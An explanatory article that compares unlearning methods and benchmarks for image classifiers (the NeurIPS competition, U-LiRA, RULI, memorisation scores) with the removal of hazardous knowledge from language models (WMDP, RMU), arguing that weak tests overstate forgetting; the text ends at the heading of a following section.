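# What unlearning benchmarks for image classifiers teach about removing hazardous knowledge from language models

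## Deleting training images and removing hazardous knowledge

Machine unlearning means altering a trained model so that it no longer reflects a chosen part of what it learned. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) traces the term to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang. The early motive was mostly privacy. European data-protection law lets people demand the deletion of their personal data, and neural networks memorise individual training examples, so a company that deletes a photograph from its database may still hold a trace of it in a model. Discarding the model and training a new one without the photograph is certain to remove that trace. Retraining a large network for every request takes too much computation, so unlearning methods try to get the same result with less.

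Researchers developed most of the early unlearning methods and tests on image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Some later applied the same tools to large language models to remove hazardous knowledge, meaning knowledge that would materially help someone build a weapon or carry out a serious attack. Deleting training images and removing hazardous knowledge are both called unlearning and share several algorithms, but they differ in what counts as success.

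### Forgetting training images

A typical case is a 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A network had learned to estimate people's ages from photographs of their faces, and some of those people then asked for their data to be deleted. Entrants had to remove the influence of those photographs while keeping the network about as good at estimating ages as before. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,121 teams took part and that the rules allowed a method about a fifth of the time full retraining would take.

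The forget set contains the images to erase, and the retain set contains the rest of the training data. An unlearning method takes the original model, which was trained on both sets, and returns the unlearned model. Engineers compare the unlearned model with a retrained model, which they train from scratch on the retain set alone. Because the retrained model was not trained on the forget set, its behavior on those images is the standard for complete forgetting.

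An age predictor retrained without the forgotten faces still gets many of their ages right, because it has learned from thousands of other people what a forty-year-old looks like. Zero accuracy on the forget set would therefore be the wrong target. It could even harm privacy, as Kurmanji and colleagues point out, since an unusually high error on one person's photograph can reveal that somebody deleted it. An observer who looks for such signs is running a membership inference attack, an attempt to tell from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. Over-unlearning can mean either pushing performance on the forget set below that of the retrained model or damaging knowledge that should stay.

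Comparing a single unlearned model with a single retrained one is not enough, because training depends on chance: the random starting weights and the order of the data change the outcome every time. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore compare two probability distributions over weights. Write $D$ for the full training set, $S$ for the forget set, $D \setminus S$ for the retain set, $\mathcal{A}$ for the training algorithm and $\mathcal{U}$ for the unlearning algorithm. Then $\mathcal{U}$ achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set $R$ of possible weights,

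$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), S, D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S) \in R] + \delta$$

For any property that a set of weights might have, the probability that retraining produces weights with that property must be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the probability that unlearning does, plus a small allowance δ. The same must hold with retraining and unlearning swapped. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1 and about 20 when ε is 3.

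The parameters ε and δ limit how well someone can guess whether a model came from retraining or from unlearning. If δ is 0 and the guesser is wrong equally often about both kinds of model, the error rate is at least $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. At ε = 0.1 this minimum is over 47%, close to the 50% of random guessing. At ε = 3 it is below 5%, so a good guesser could be right nearly every time. When both parameters are 0, retraining and unlearning produce the same distribution of models. This is called exact unlearning, and the only known way to achieve it for neural networks is to retrain all or part of the model. Methods that need less computation are approximate, and theory generally gives no value of ε for them, so researchers have to estimate it by attacking the models.

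Kurmanji and colleagues cite two objections to this definition. Thudi and others proved that training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce arbitrarily similar weights, so matching a retrained model's weights does not establish that a model has forgotten anything. Goel and others argue that retraining with different settings produces a different model, so a method may score worse merely because it doesn't match one particular retrained model. Comparing whole distributions reduces the second problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the training settings stay fixed.

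They argue that forgetting means different things in different applications. For privacy, the error on the forget set should rise only as high as the retrained model's. For removing a harmful bias, they want the highest error possible, because the model should never reproduce the forget set's labels. Removing hazardous knowledge looks more like removing a bias.

### Removing hazardous knowledge from a language model

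Deleting someone's photographs is supposed to leave a classifier's abilities intact, whereas removing hazardous knowledge is supposed to eliminate an ability. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) distinguish data removal, which concerns identifiable training examples, from capability control, which concerns what a model can do. Their goal for safety is that the updated system neither exhibit nor retain the knowledge demonstrated in a set of sample texts, while its performance on unrelated tasks stays the same.

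Removing hazardous knowledge is appealing because of jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering questions it was trained to refuse. A model that merely refuses still has the knowledge to answer. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that an unlearned model would be safer even after a successful jailbreak, because it would lack the knowledge to give a useful answer. Unlearning therefore succeeds if the model performs poorly on the dangerous subject but keeps its general ability. They had no retrained model to compare against, so they used test scores instead.

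Their benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has become the usual test. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 cover biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Academics and technical consultants based the questions on threat models of how an attacker would proceed. For a pathogen, the steps run from choosing an agent through designing, building and testing it. The questions cost more than $200,000 to write, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

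Publishing the most dangerous facts would defeat the purpose of the benchmark, so its questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous material. This assumes that a model that can't answer these questions can't answer questions about the hazardous material either. Li and colleagues tested that assumption directly once, using 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to release. A model's accuracy on these was close to its accuracy on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This supports using the public questions as a proxy in biology, but only for one model and one unlearning method.

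The forget set also differs between the two tasks. In the image task it lists every example whose influence must be removed, while in WMDP it is only a sample of texts on the unwanted subject, and the method has to generalise from them to the whole subject without seeing the test questions. The biology sample consists of the research papers behind the questions, and the cybersecurity sample consists of passages from the code-sharing site GitHub that a language model had graded for offensive cybersecurity content. The retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues had also assembled retain sets of harmless biology and computing texts, but found that their method worked better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget text, because similar material retaught the model what it had just lost.

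To score a model on WMDP, the tester gives it each question without worked examples and takes as its answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it rates most probable. Guessing earns 25%, so the ideal unlearned model scores about 25% on WMDP and keeps its scores on other tests. The main one is MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, with MT-Bench, a graded conversation test, as a check on fluency. Zephyr-7B, a small open model of the time, scored 63.7% on WMDP's biology questions, 44.0% on its cybersecurity questions and 58.1% on MMLU. After unlearning with RMU, the method released with WMDP, it scored 31.2%, 28.2% and 57.1%.

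That is close to success by the benchmark's own standard, though the MMLU average hides some over-unlearning. Zephyr's score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, and its score on computer security fell from 65% to 45%. The WMDP scores also need careful interpretation, because a model that fails to pick the right letter may still know the answer. Li and colleagues used the chemistry questions only for measurement and did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of ordinary chemical knowledge.

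*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses the WMDP texts as the forget set and Wikitext as the retain set, and evaluates methods by their WMDP and MMLU scores.

### The methods and their losses

The methods that recur in both fields start from the original model's weights, $w^o$, and train further. They differ in the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Let $\ell(x, y; w)$ be the ordinary training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model with weights $w$ assigns to the correct output $y$ for the input $x$. The output $y$ is the class label in a classifier and the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model, where the loss is an average over the text. Let $L_f(w)$ and $L_r(w)$ be the means of this loss over the forget set and the retain set, respectively.

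Fine-tuning on the retain set is ordinary training on the permitted data:

$$L_{\text{fine-tuning}}(w) = L_r(w)$$

The hope is that a network which practises only what it may keep will let the rest fade.

Gradient ascent, which image researchers often call NegGrad, turns the training loss on the forget set upside down:

$$L_{\text{ascent}}(w) = -L_f(w)$$

Gradient ascent increases the model's loss on the forget set, making the correct outputs less and less likely. The loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct output. It grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so the procedure has no natural stopping point. Nothing in the formula protects performance on the retain set either, which *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) gives as the reason for adding a second term.

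The version with that second term is NegGrad+ in image work and gradient difference in language work:

$$L_{\text{NegGrad+}}(w) = \alpha L_r(w) - (1-\alpha) L_f(w), \qquad L_{\text{difference}}(w) = \lambda L_r(w) - L_f(w)$$

One term preserves the model's performance on the retain set, while the other worsens it on the forget set. The two formulas are identical up to a constant factor when $\lambda = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$. The weighting matters a good deal in practice. *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) tunes α, whereas *TOFU* (2024), a language-model benchmark of questions about invented authors, gives both terms equal weight.

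Random labelling replaces the correct label of each forget example with a label $\tilde{y}$ drawn at random from the available classes, and then trains as usual:

$$L_{\text{random}}(w) = \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{x \in D_f} \ell(x, \tilde{y}; w) + L_r(w)$$

Here $D_f$ is the forget set and $N_f$ is its size. The model learns noise in place of the right answers. Kurmanji and colleagues credit the idea to Graves and others, who relabelled the forget set and retrained for a few updates. Some variants omit the retain term or weight it differently.

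SCRUB, which Kurmanji and colleagues introduced, casts the original model as a teacher with frozen weights and the unlearned model as a student that begins as an exact copy. It measures their disagreement on an input by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $d(x; w)$, a quantity that is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as they diverge. With $D_r$ for the retain set and $N_r$ for its size, the loss is

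$$L_{\text{SCRUB}}(w) = \frac{\beta}{N_r}\sum_{x \in D_r} d(x; w) + \gamma L_r(w) - \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{x \in D_f} d(x; w)$$

SCRUB trains the student to match the teacher's outputs on the retain set and to differ from them on the forget set. Pursuing both aims at once made the loss oscillate, so SCRUB alternates between a pass over the forget set to increase the disagreement and a pass over the retain set to reduce it, then finishes with extra retain passes to repair damage. This drives the forget error as high as possible, which is too high for privacy. A variant, SCRUB+R, therefore saves a copy of the model after every pass, measures the final model's error on fresh examples of the same kind as the forget set, and restores the copy whose forget error is closest to that measurement. The measurement approximates the forget error of a retrained model without requiring retraining.

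RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, is the method that Li and colleagues designed alongside WMDP. It ignores the model's outputs and works on its activations, the numbers that the network computes internally on the way to an answer. Let $h_w(t)$ be the vector of activations at one chosen layer for a token $t$, let $u$ be a random vector of length 1 that stays the same throughout training, and let $c$ be a scaling constant. Then

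$$L_{\text{RMU}}(w) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert h_w(t) - c\,u\rVert^2\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert h_w(t) - h_{w^o}(t)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $|x|$ is the number of tokens in the text $x$. On hazardous text RMU drags the activations towards a large meaningless vector that later layers cannot make sense of, and on other text it holds them where they were. An earlier version steered towards a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge. Further experiments showed that the size of the vector did the work and its direction hardly mattered, so random directions replaced the novice one. RMU also changes rather little of the network: it updates weights in three neighbouring layers only, the fifth to seventh in Zephyr-7B.

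### What passed from image work to language models

Nearly all the methods on this list were first used on classifiers. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes gradient ascent and gradient difference as baselines that language-model researchers borrowed from vision, and *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, also traces gradient ascent to vision. The borrowed methods needed some adjustment for language models. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), another method from vision, shrinks weights that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set.

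| Method | In image work | In language-model work |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | A baseline in its own right | Mostly a term inside other losses |
| Gradient ascent | Raises the loss on class labels | Raises the loss on next tokens |
| NegGrad+ / gradient difference | Same formula, with a tuned weight | Same formula, sometimes with equal weights |
| Random labels | Random classes | Incorrect answers or continuations |
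| SCRUB | Compares class probabilities | Compares next-token probabilities |
| SSD | Ranks weights by their effect on the classification loss | Ranks weights by their effect on the next-token loss |
| RMU | None | Designed for hazardous knowledge |

Unlearning methods taken from work on image classifiers are still used as baselines for language models. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) compares against gradient ascent and gradient difference on three language tasks, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tests SCRUB alongside gradient ascent. The WMDP experiments included SCRUB and SSD among the baselines for RMU. So when a finding about one of these methods on images seems to recur in language models, the algorithm is often the same, and the comparison is more than an analogy.

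### Suppression and removal

Suppose somebody applies an unlearning method to a language model, targeting the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia. When asked for the capital, the model now answers "Sydney" or produces gibberish. Two different changes in the model may explain this.

Suppression stops a model from showing information in its outputs but leaves it in the weights. For example, a model that has stopped naming Canberra as Australia's capital might do so again after a little further training on the capitals of other countries, in texts that never mention Canberra. Those texts could not have taught the fact, so the weights must still have held it. Removal takes the information out of the weights, so to recover the fact, the model needs about as much training on texts that state it as a model that never had it.

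Asking the model "what is the capital of Australia?" cannot distinguish the two cases, because it fails to answer correctly in both. That requires a recovery test, which is any attempt to bring back supposedly forgotten information through prompts, internal activations or weights. The Canberra experiment is a relearning test, a recovery test that trains the unlearned model further and measures what information returns.

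Ren and colleagues make a similar distinction, but they base it on what a method is intended to do. They class gradient ascent and related methods as aiming at removal, and RMU and training on incorrect labels as aiming at suppression, but they also ask whether the methods intended for removal achieve it. They suggest that suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge, whereas data-protection law may require removal. This view is reasonable for a model that its owner keeps on a server and lets people query. It is much harder to defend once anyone can download the weights and train them further, a situation that Li and colleagues excluded from the threat RMU was meant to address.

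Work on image classifiers found that weak tests overstated how much models had forgotten, that simple baselines with properly chosen settings were hard for newer methods to beat, and that information that no longer appeared in a classifier's outputs often remained in its weights. If the same holds for language models, a WMDP score near 25% could come from a test too weak to detect the knowledge, a newer method's advantage could come from comparing it with poorly tuned methods, and a model that looks ignorant of virology could recall it after a short training run.

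## How tests on image classifiers overstated forgetting

For years, most tests of unlearning on image classifiers averaged results over the whole forget set, and by that standard the best methods came close to complete forgetting. When researchers examined some of the same methods one image at a time, they found a good deal of remaining information that the averages had hidden.

### Accuracy on the forget set

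The simplest test compares the unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set with that of a model retrained without it. Triantafillou and colleagues call the difference the accuracy gap and think it is probably the most common measure of forgetting in the literature. In their age-prediction task, models retrained without the forgotten faces still got 85.6% of them right, while models fine-tuned on the retain set got 93.6% right, a gap of 8 percentage points.

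A gap of zero is weak evidence of forgetting, because it only compares how many images each model classifies correctly. If the retrained model gets 170 of the 200 images in a forget set right, an unlearned model that also gets 170 right has no gap, even if its 30 errors are on different images and the two models therefore differ on 60. Accuracy also doesn't measure confidence. A classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 51% scores the same as one that gives it 99.9%, although the higher figure is a much stronger hint that the image was in the training set.

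### One rule for every image

Membership inference attacks use the model's confidence, which accuracy does not measure. Unlearning researchers usually used population attacks, which apply a single decision rule to all images. In a typical one, designed by Kurmanji and colleagues, the tester records the unlearned model's loss on equal numbers of forget images and test images from outside the training data. The tester fits a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to half of these losses to predict from an image's loss whether it came from the forget set or the test set, then measures the classifier's accuracy on the other half. If the accuracy is 50%, the classifier does no better than chance, and the unlearning method passes.

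Some testers train shadow models, which are extra models built the same way as the one under attack, and use them to learn how outputs on training images differ from outputs on other images. Others fit a rule that separates retained images from test images by how widely the model spreads its probabilities over the classes, then check which group the rule puts the forget images in.

*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) set out to measure a weakness that these attacks share. The loss on an image depends on how hard the image is to classify as well as on whether the model trained on it. A clear photograph of a ship may get a low loss from a model that never trained on it, while a murky one may keep a fairly high loss even after training. A population attack applies the same loss threshold to both photographs. It may therefore fail, with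 a score of 50%, either because the unlearning worked or because the threshold was too crude.

### U-LiRA: a separate rule for each image

A per-example attack has its own decision rule for each image. Hayes and colleagues' version, U-LiRA, adapts the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which Carlini and others had built for ordinary membership inference. For one image $x$ with correct label $y$, it works like this:

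1. Draw a training set that includes the image and train a shadow model on it.
2. Apply the unlearning method to that model to remove the image. Separately, train another model on the same data without the image.
3. Record the probability $p$ that each of these two models assigns to the correct label, and rescale it as $\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The rescaling stretches out probabilities near 0 and 1, so that the values form something closer to a bell curve.
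4. Repeat with many freshly drawn training sets.
5. Fit one Gaussian, with mean $\mu_u$ and variance $\sigma_u^2$, to the values from the unlearned models, and another, with mean $\mu_r$ and variance $\sigma_r^2$, to the values from the retrained models.
6. Run the image through the model under attack, which gives its correct label some probability $p^*$, and compute the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi(p^*);\, \mu_u, \sigma_u^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi(p^*);\, \mu_r, \sigma_r^2)}$$

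Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the Gaussian curve at the observed value. If Λ exceeds 1, the attacker concludes that the model was trained on the image and then unlearned it. The corresponding probability is $\Lambda/(1+\Lambda)$, which should be one half for every forget image if unlearning is perfect.

Suppose models retrained without a photograph typically give its correct label a probability of about 95%, a rescaled value of 3, while models that unlearned it give about 73%, a rescaled value of 1. Let both Gaussians have a standard deviation of 1. If the model under attack gives 73%, the likelihood ratio is $e^2$, or about 7.4, and the attacker can be 88% sure that the model unlearned the photograph. For a harder photograph, to which retrained models also give about 73%, the same output would be typical of a retrained model. A population attack can't use this difference because it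 doesn't measure what is normal for each photograph.

U-LiRA assumes an attacker who knows the training procedure and the unlearning method and can draw on similar data. Few real attackers would have all of that. Hayes and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that privacy is generally about the worst case, and that few unlearning methods come with a statement of which attackers they should withstand. But this attacker looks only at a network's outputs, so U-LiRA can't rule out traces in the network's internal features.

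### What the stronger attack found

Hayes and colleagues tried both kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. They trained 256 networks of a common design, ResNet-18, each on a random half of the images, so each image was in the training data of 128 networks on average. They then applied an unlearning method to each network 40 times, with a different forget set each time, which produced 10,240 unlearned models. Each forget set contained 200 random images from a single class, because earlier work had found this setting the hardest for attackers.

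Hayes and colleagues used half of the unlearned models as shadow models and the other half as targets. For each image, they used 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 that had unlearned other images but had never trained on this one. They tuned each of seven unlearning methods and discarded runs that failed by the method's own criteria.

Without any unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. The strongest unlearning methods were SCRUB and ℓ1-sparse, which fine-tunes on the retain set while pushing weights towards zero. Against these two, the population attack was right less than 55% of the time, but U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. For instance, if the population attack is right 54% of the time, 4 points better than a coin toss, U-LiRA is right 58% to 62% of the time. The population attack alone would therefore have made the forgotten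 images seem nearly safe. It did worse even though its attacker fitted the rule to labelled outputs from the very model under attack, whereas U-LiRA had to learn from other models.

These figures also put an upper bound on the overstatement. The population attack's advantage was under 5 points, so U-LiRA's was under 15, compared with at least 28 before unlearning. SCRUB and ℓ1-sparse had removed a good part of the signal, but much less than the population attack suggested.

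The two attacks also ranked the methods in a similar order. An attack that takes little compute may therefore be good enough for choosing between methods, even when it gives a poor estimate of how much any of them made a model forget. But when Triantafillou and colleagues ran a population attack on the leading competition entries, its ranking differed from that of their image-by-image score. Their estimates were too noisy to be conclusive. Two tests may be more likely to produce similar rankings when the methods differ widely in quality than when all of them are strong.

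Hayes and colleagues found that every method made some forget images easier to identify than they had been before unlearning, so a person who asks for a photograph to be deleted could end up more exposed. Some people who had not requested deletion also became more exposed. U-LiRA became more successful on over half of the retained images tested after SCRUB or ℓ1-sparse, and on nearly 70% of them after NegGrad+. This is probably because these methods train further on the retain set, which encourages the network to memorise it more closely.

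The absolute numbers may not hold for better classifiers. The networks were trained on half the usual data without data augmentation (routinely flipping and cropping training images) and reached only 73% accuracy on new images. Networks that overfit this badly are easier to attack. The comparison between the two attacks is more trustworthy because both were tested on the same kind of networks.

U-LiRA can also be too weak. It fits Gaussians for convenience, but unlearning can produce outputs that don't follow a bell curve. In an artificial case where the outputs of unlearned models formed two separate clumps, U-LiRA was right about 58% of the time, while an attack that estimated the shape of the distribution directly, using kernel density estimation, was right nearly 80% of the time. On one real CIFAR-10 image, U-LiRA was right 50.1% of the time and the other attack 55.6%. The failure of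 a stronger attack is better evidence of forgetting, but it still isn't proof.

### How the NeurIPS competition scored forgetting

The organisers of the 2023 competition also tested image by image and expressed the result in terms of ε, which limits how well anyone can tell unlearned models from retrained ones. The classifiers sorted photographs of people into ten age groups. The forget set was about 2% of the training data, and all of each person's photographs were in the same set. Entrants submitted code without seeing the photographs or the models, and the organisers kept the details of their attacks secret so that nobody could design a method around them.

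During the competition, the organisers ran each entry 512 times on a single original model and compared the results with 512 retrained models. Their later analysis used 1,024 models of each kind. For each image in the forget set, they recorded the rescaled probability that each model assigned to the correct age group, which gave one set of values for unlearned models and another for retrained models. They then tried many simple rules for separating the two sets. Some rules used one threshold and assigned values above it to one kind of model and values below it to the other. Others used two thresholds and assigned values between them to the kind of model with the narrower distribution. The two-threshold rules matter because an unlearning method can match the typical output of a retrained model and still produce outputs that vary too little or too much.

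A rule can make two kinds of error. In the competition's terms, a false positive is an unlearned model that the rule takes for a retrained one, and a false negative is a retrained model that it takes for an unlearned one. Writing FPR and FNR for the rates of these errors, the estimate of ε is

$$\hat\varepsilon = \max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-\text{FPR}}{\text{FNR}},\ \log\frac{1-\delta-\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}}\right\}$$

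The organisers kept the largest value that any rule achieved on an image, since unlearning has to withstand the strongest attack.

When δ = 0, a best rule that is wrong 45% of the time about both kinds of model gives an estimated ε of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If it is wrong 20% of the time, the estimate is log(0.80/0.20), about 1.39. Lopsided errors can produce much larger values. Suppose a rule mistakes half of the retrained models for unlearned ones, but only 1% of the unlearned models for retrained ones. Its average error is about 25%, so judged by accuracy alone it looks weaker than the rule that is wrong 20% of the time. Yet it gives an ε of log(0.50/0.01), about 3.9, because an attacker who uses it to conclude that a model was retrained is almost certainly right.

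Each image then earned points based on its ε, and the points halved with each 0.5 step up in ε. An image with an ε of 0.20 earned four times as many points as one with an ε of 1.39. The forgetting score was the average over the forget set. To get the final score, the organisers multiplied the forgetting score by the ratio of the unlearned model's accuracy to the retrained model's, once for the retain set and once for the test set, so an entry that ruined the classifier's accuracy couldn't win.

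Triantafillou and colleagues compared these forgetting scores with accuracy gaps. Several methods with similar gaps had very different forgetting scores, so they concluded that the gap is a poor proxy for unlearning as defined by ε and δ. This problem is more serious than the one Hayes and colleagues found with population attacks. Those attacks may still rank the best method first even if they exaggerate every method's success, but the accuracy gap could fail to distinguish a method that forgets well from one that does not.

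The competition's score is still an average. An image with an ε of 3 already earns very few points, so a method loses hardly anything more if that image is completely exposed. A method that forgets every image equally well would lose only a twentieth of its score if it instead failed entirely on 5% of them. The organisers considered scoring each method by its worst image, but this seemed too pessimistic and gave many methods similar scores.

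### Why averages hide failures

Averages would do little harm if a method forgot all images to the same degree. In practice it doesn't, partly because the network did not memorise them to the same degree in the first place. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, used a memorisation score that Feldman had defined earlier. For an image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, it is

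$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[f(x_i)=y_i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[f(x_i)=y_i \mid \text{trained without } i]$$

where the probabilities are over repeated training runs. An ordinary picture of a frog might have a score near zero, because thousands of other frogs teach the network to recognise it. A mislabelled or very unusual picture might have a score near 1, since the network can get it "right" only by memorising it.

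Zhao and colleagues built three forget sets of 3,000 images each from CIFAR-10, with low, medium and high memorisation scores. They rated each unlearned model by how closely its accuracy matched a retrained model's on the forget, retain and test sets. The original model rated well on the low-memorisation set without any unlearning, because a model retrained without those images would still classify them correctly. It rated very badly on the high-memorisation set, where most unlearning methods also did worse than on the low-memorisation set.

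The great majority of training images have low memorisation scores, so a random forget set consists mostly of images that need almost no unlearning. A method can therefore look successful on average even if it fails on the few memorised images. Those images most need protection, because the network's behavior on them depends most on having trained on them.

Methods based on random labels showed the reverse pattern. They did comparatively well on memorised images but badly on easy ones, because they over-unlearned, driving accuracy below that of a retrained model. If a forget set contains both kinds of image, errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

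The methods add to the problem by stopping at the same point for every image. SCRUB's stopping rule, for example, is based on accuracy across the whole forget set. Hayes and colleagues point out that images lose their influence at different rates, so when the average reaches the right level, the method has removed too little of some images' influence and too much of others'. A per-example attack can exploit both errors.

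An experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports this explanation. They fine-tuned a model on the retain set to unlearn a forget set with equal numbers of images of low, medium and high memorisation. This scored 0.849 on their scale, where 1 is a perfect match with retraining. Unlearning the three groups one after another, from least to most memorised, raised the score to 0.937. Splitting the same images into three random groups scored 0.712, so the gain came from grouping images by memorisation, not from working in smaller batches. Because the scale uses average accuracies, it could miss mismatches within each group.

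Zhao and colleagues found that memorisation isn't the only thing that makes unlearning harder. It was also harder when the network represented the forget images much as it represented the retained ones, because erasing the forget images then tends to damage what the network learned from the retained ones. In the competition, a few images had a high ε under all twelve methods that the organisers compared, but the hardest images were largely different for the two methods with the best forgetting scores, so a tester who finds the weak points of one method can't assume that another has the same ones.

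Chance also affects test results. Hayes and colleagues attacked 100 models that had unlearned the same CIFAR-10 image with SCRUB. The models differed only in the order in which they saw the data during training and unlearning. The attack, U-LiRA, identified the image as unlearned in 90 models and missed it in ten. Someone who tested only one of those ten would have thought the image was safe.

### The cost of testing each image

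A tester can measure an accuracy gap with one unlearned and one retrained model. Per-example attacks need many of each, because the tester has to know how outputs on each image vary between training runs. In the most rigorous version of the competition's evaluation, Triantafillou and colleagues used 1,024 fresh models of each kind for each estimate of the forgetting score, and made 20 estimates to measure the uncertainty. That requires training 20,480 original models to apply unlearning to and 20,480 retrained ones.

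They found some ways to reduce the computation. Reusing one set of 1,024 original and 1,024 retrained models for all 20 estimates, or drawing repeatedly from a pool of 8,192 models of each kind, gave similar scores and the same ranking of methods. The version that needed the least computation, which they had used in the competition, started every unlearning run from the same original model. It underrated one of the leading entries. That method adds no random noise of its own, so it may need varied starting points to reproduce the variety of retrained models.

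Even the less demanding versions take far more computation than retraining the model once, so a company that had to run such a test after every deletion request would do better to retrain. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that a developer could test a method thoroughly once and then rely on it for later requests, but this works only if the method's performance doesn't change unexpectedly with new data. The differences between easy and memorised images give some reason to doubt that.

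U-LiRA takes a manageable amount of compute for a ResNet-18 but a prohibitive amount for a large language model trained from scratch. When Hayes and colleagues tried it on a language model, they attacked only examples they had added by fine-tuning.

### RULI and the choice of images

When a forget set is chosen at random, even a per-example attack targets mostly easy images. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, therefore built an attack called RULI that concentrates on highly memorised images. They first ran ordinary LiRA on models that had unlearned nothing, to find the images whose presence in the training data was easiest to detect. They then built a forget set from these memorised images and others whose presence was hard to detect, applied an unlearning method, and attacked only the memorised ones.

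Besides the attack's average accuracy, they reported how many unlearned images it catches when it wrongly flags only 1% of images that were never in the training data. Guessing would catch 1%. This measure matters because an attacker who is certain about a few people can do serious harm even if he has to guess about everyone else. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs.

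| Images attacked | Attack | SCRUB: accuracy | SCRUB: caught at 1% false alarms | ℓ1-sparse: accuracy | ℓ1-sparse: caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from one class | U-LiRA | 53.75% | 1.13% | 50.2% | 0.5% |
| Random, from one class | RULI | 53.32% | 1.7% | 51.73% | 1.37% |
| Highly memorised | U-LiRA | 62.8% | 8.6% | 55.7% | 1.6% |
| Highly memorised | RULI | 65.5% | 11.8% | 54.4% | 1.4% |

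Most of the gain came from the choice of images. For SCRUB, moving from random to memorised images raised the share U-LiRA caught from 1.13% to 8.6%, while replacing U-LiRA with RULI on the random images hardly changed the share caught. Population attacks remained weak even on memorised images. Across four unlearning methods on CIFAR-10, RULI caught on average almost 12 times as many images as population attacks did at the same rate of false alarms. On a more modern network, a vision transformer fine-tuned on a larger image collection, RULI caught 10.9% of the memorised images after SCRUB, while a population attack caught 1.0%.

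In the first row of the table, U-LiRA was barely better than guessing on random images from one class, although Hayes and colleagues had found a clear advantage in the same setting. Naderloui and colleagues wrote their own version of U-LiRA, used about 30 shadow models per image and role where the original had 128, and attacked networks with at least 88% test accuracy instead of 73%. Any of these differences might explain the weaker result. It is therefore uncertain how badly population attacks understate the exposure of ordinary images, though the evidence is firmer for highly memorised ones.

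The accuracy gap also failed to reveal a difference between two unlearning methods that RULI detected. On a mixed forget set, the gap was 7.5 points after SCRUB and 7.75 points after a version of gradient ascent with extra fine-tuning. RULI detected 8.53% of the memorised images after SCRUB and 22.75% after the gradient ascent method.

Naderloui and colleagues changed the attack itself by replacing the Gaussians with kernel density estimation and separating two quantities that U-LiRA treats as one. Privacy leakage is how well an outsider who has only the unlearned model can tell the images it unlearned from images that were never in its training data. Efficacy is how closely the unlearned model's outputs on forgotten images match those of a retrained model. U-LiRA as written uses retrained models as its reference for both. But an outsider cannot query a retrained model, and unlearning also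 changes a network's outputs on images outside the forget set. RULI's privacy test therefore takes its reference from models that never trained on the image but have unlearned others. Hayes and colleagues had done the same in their CIFAR-10 experiment, so the objection applies to their algorithm as written more than to their results.

RULI also needs fewer models, because each shadow model serves as a reference for many images. Naderloui and colleagues estimate that testing 1,200 target images with RULI takes about 36 times as much computation as training one shadow model, compared with about 270 times for U-LiRA. That is practical for small classifiers but still takes far more computation than retraining once.

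Measuring privacy leakage and similarity to retraining separately changes the assessment of ℓ1-sparse. RULI's privacy test on memorised images was right only 54.4% of the time, so the method leaked little. But the efficacy test, which is meant to distinguish unlearned from retrained outputs, was right 81.1% of the time, so the method imitated retraining poorly. In a related experiment, its accuracy was 94.84% on the whole retain set but 45.10% on the highly memorised images in that set, compared with 96.19% for a retrained model. The method had reduced accuracy on memorised images that it should have kept, and the average over the retain set hid this.

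## Why benchmark scores overstate forgetting in language models

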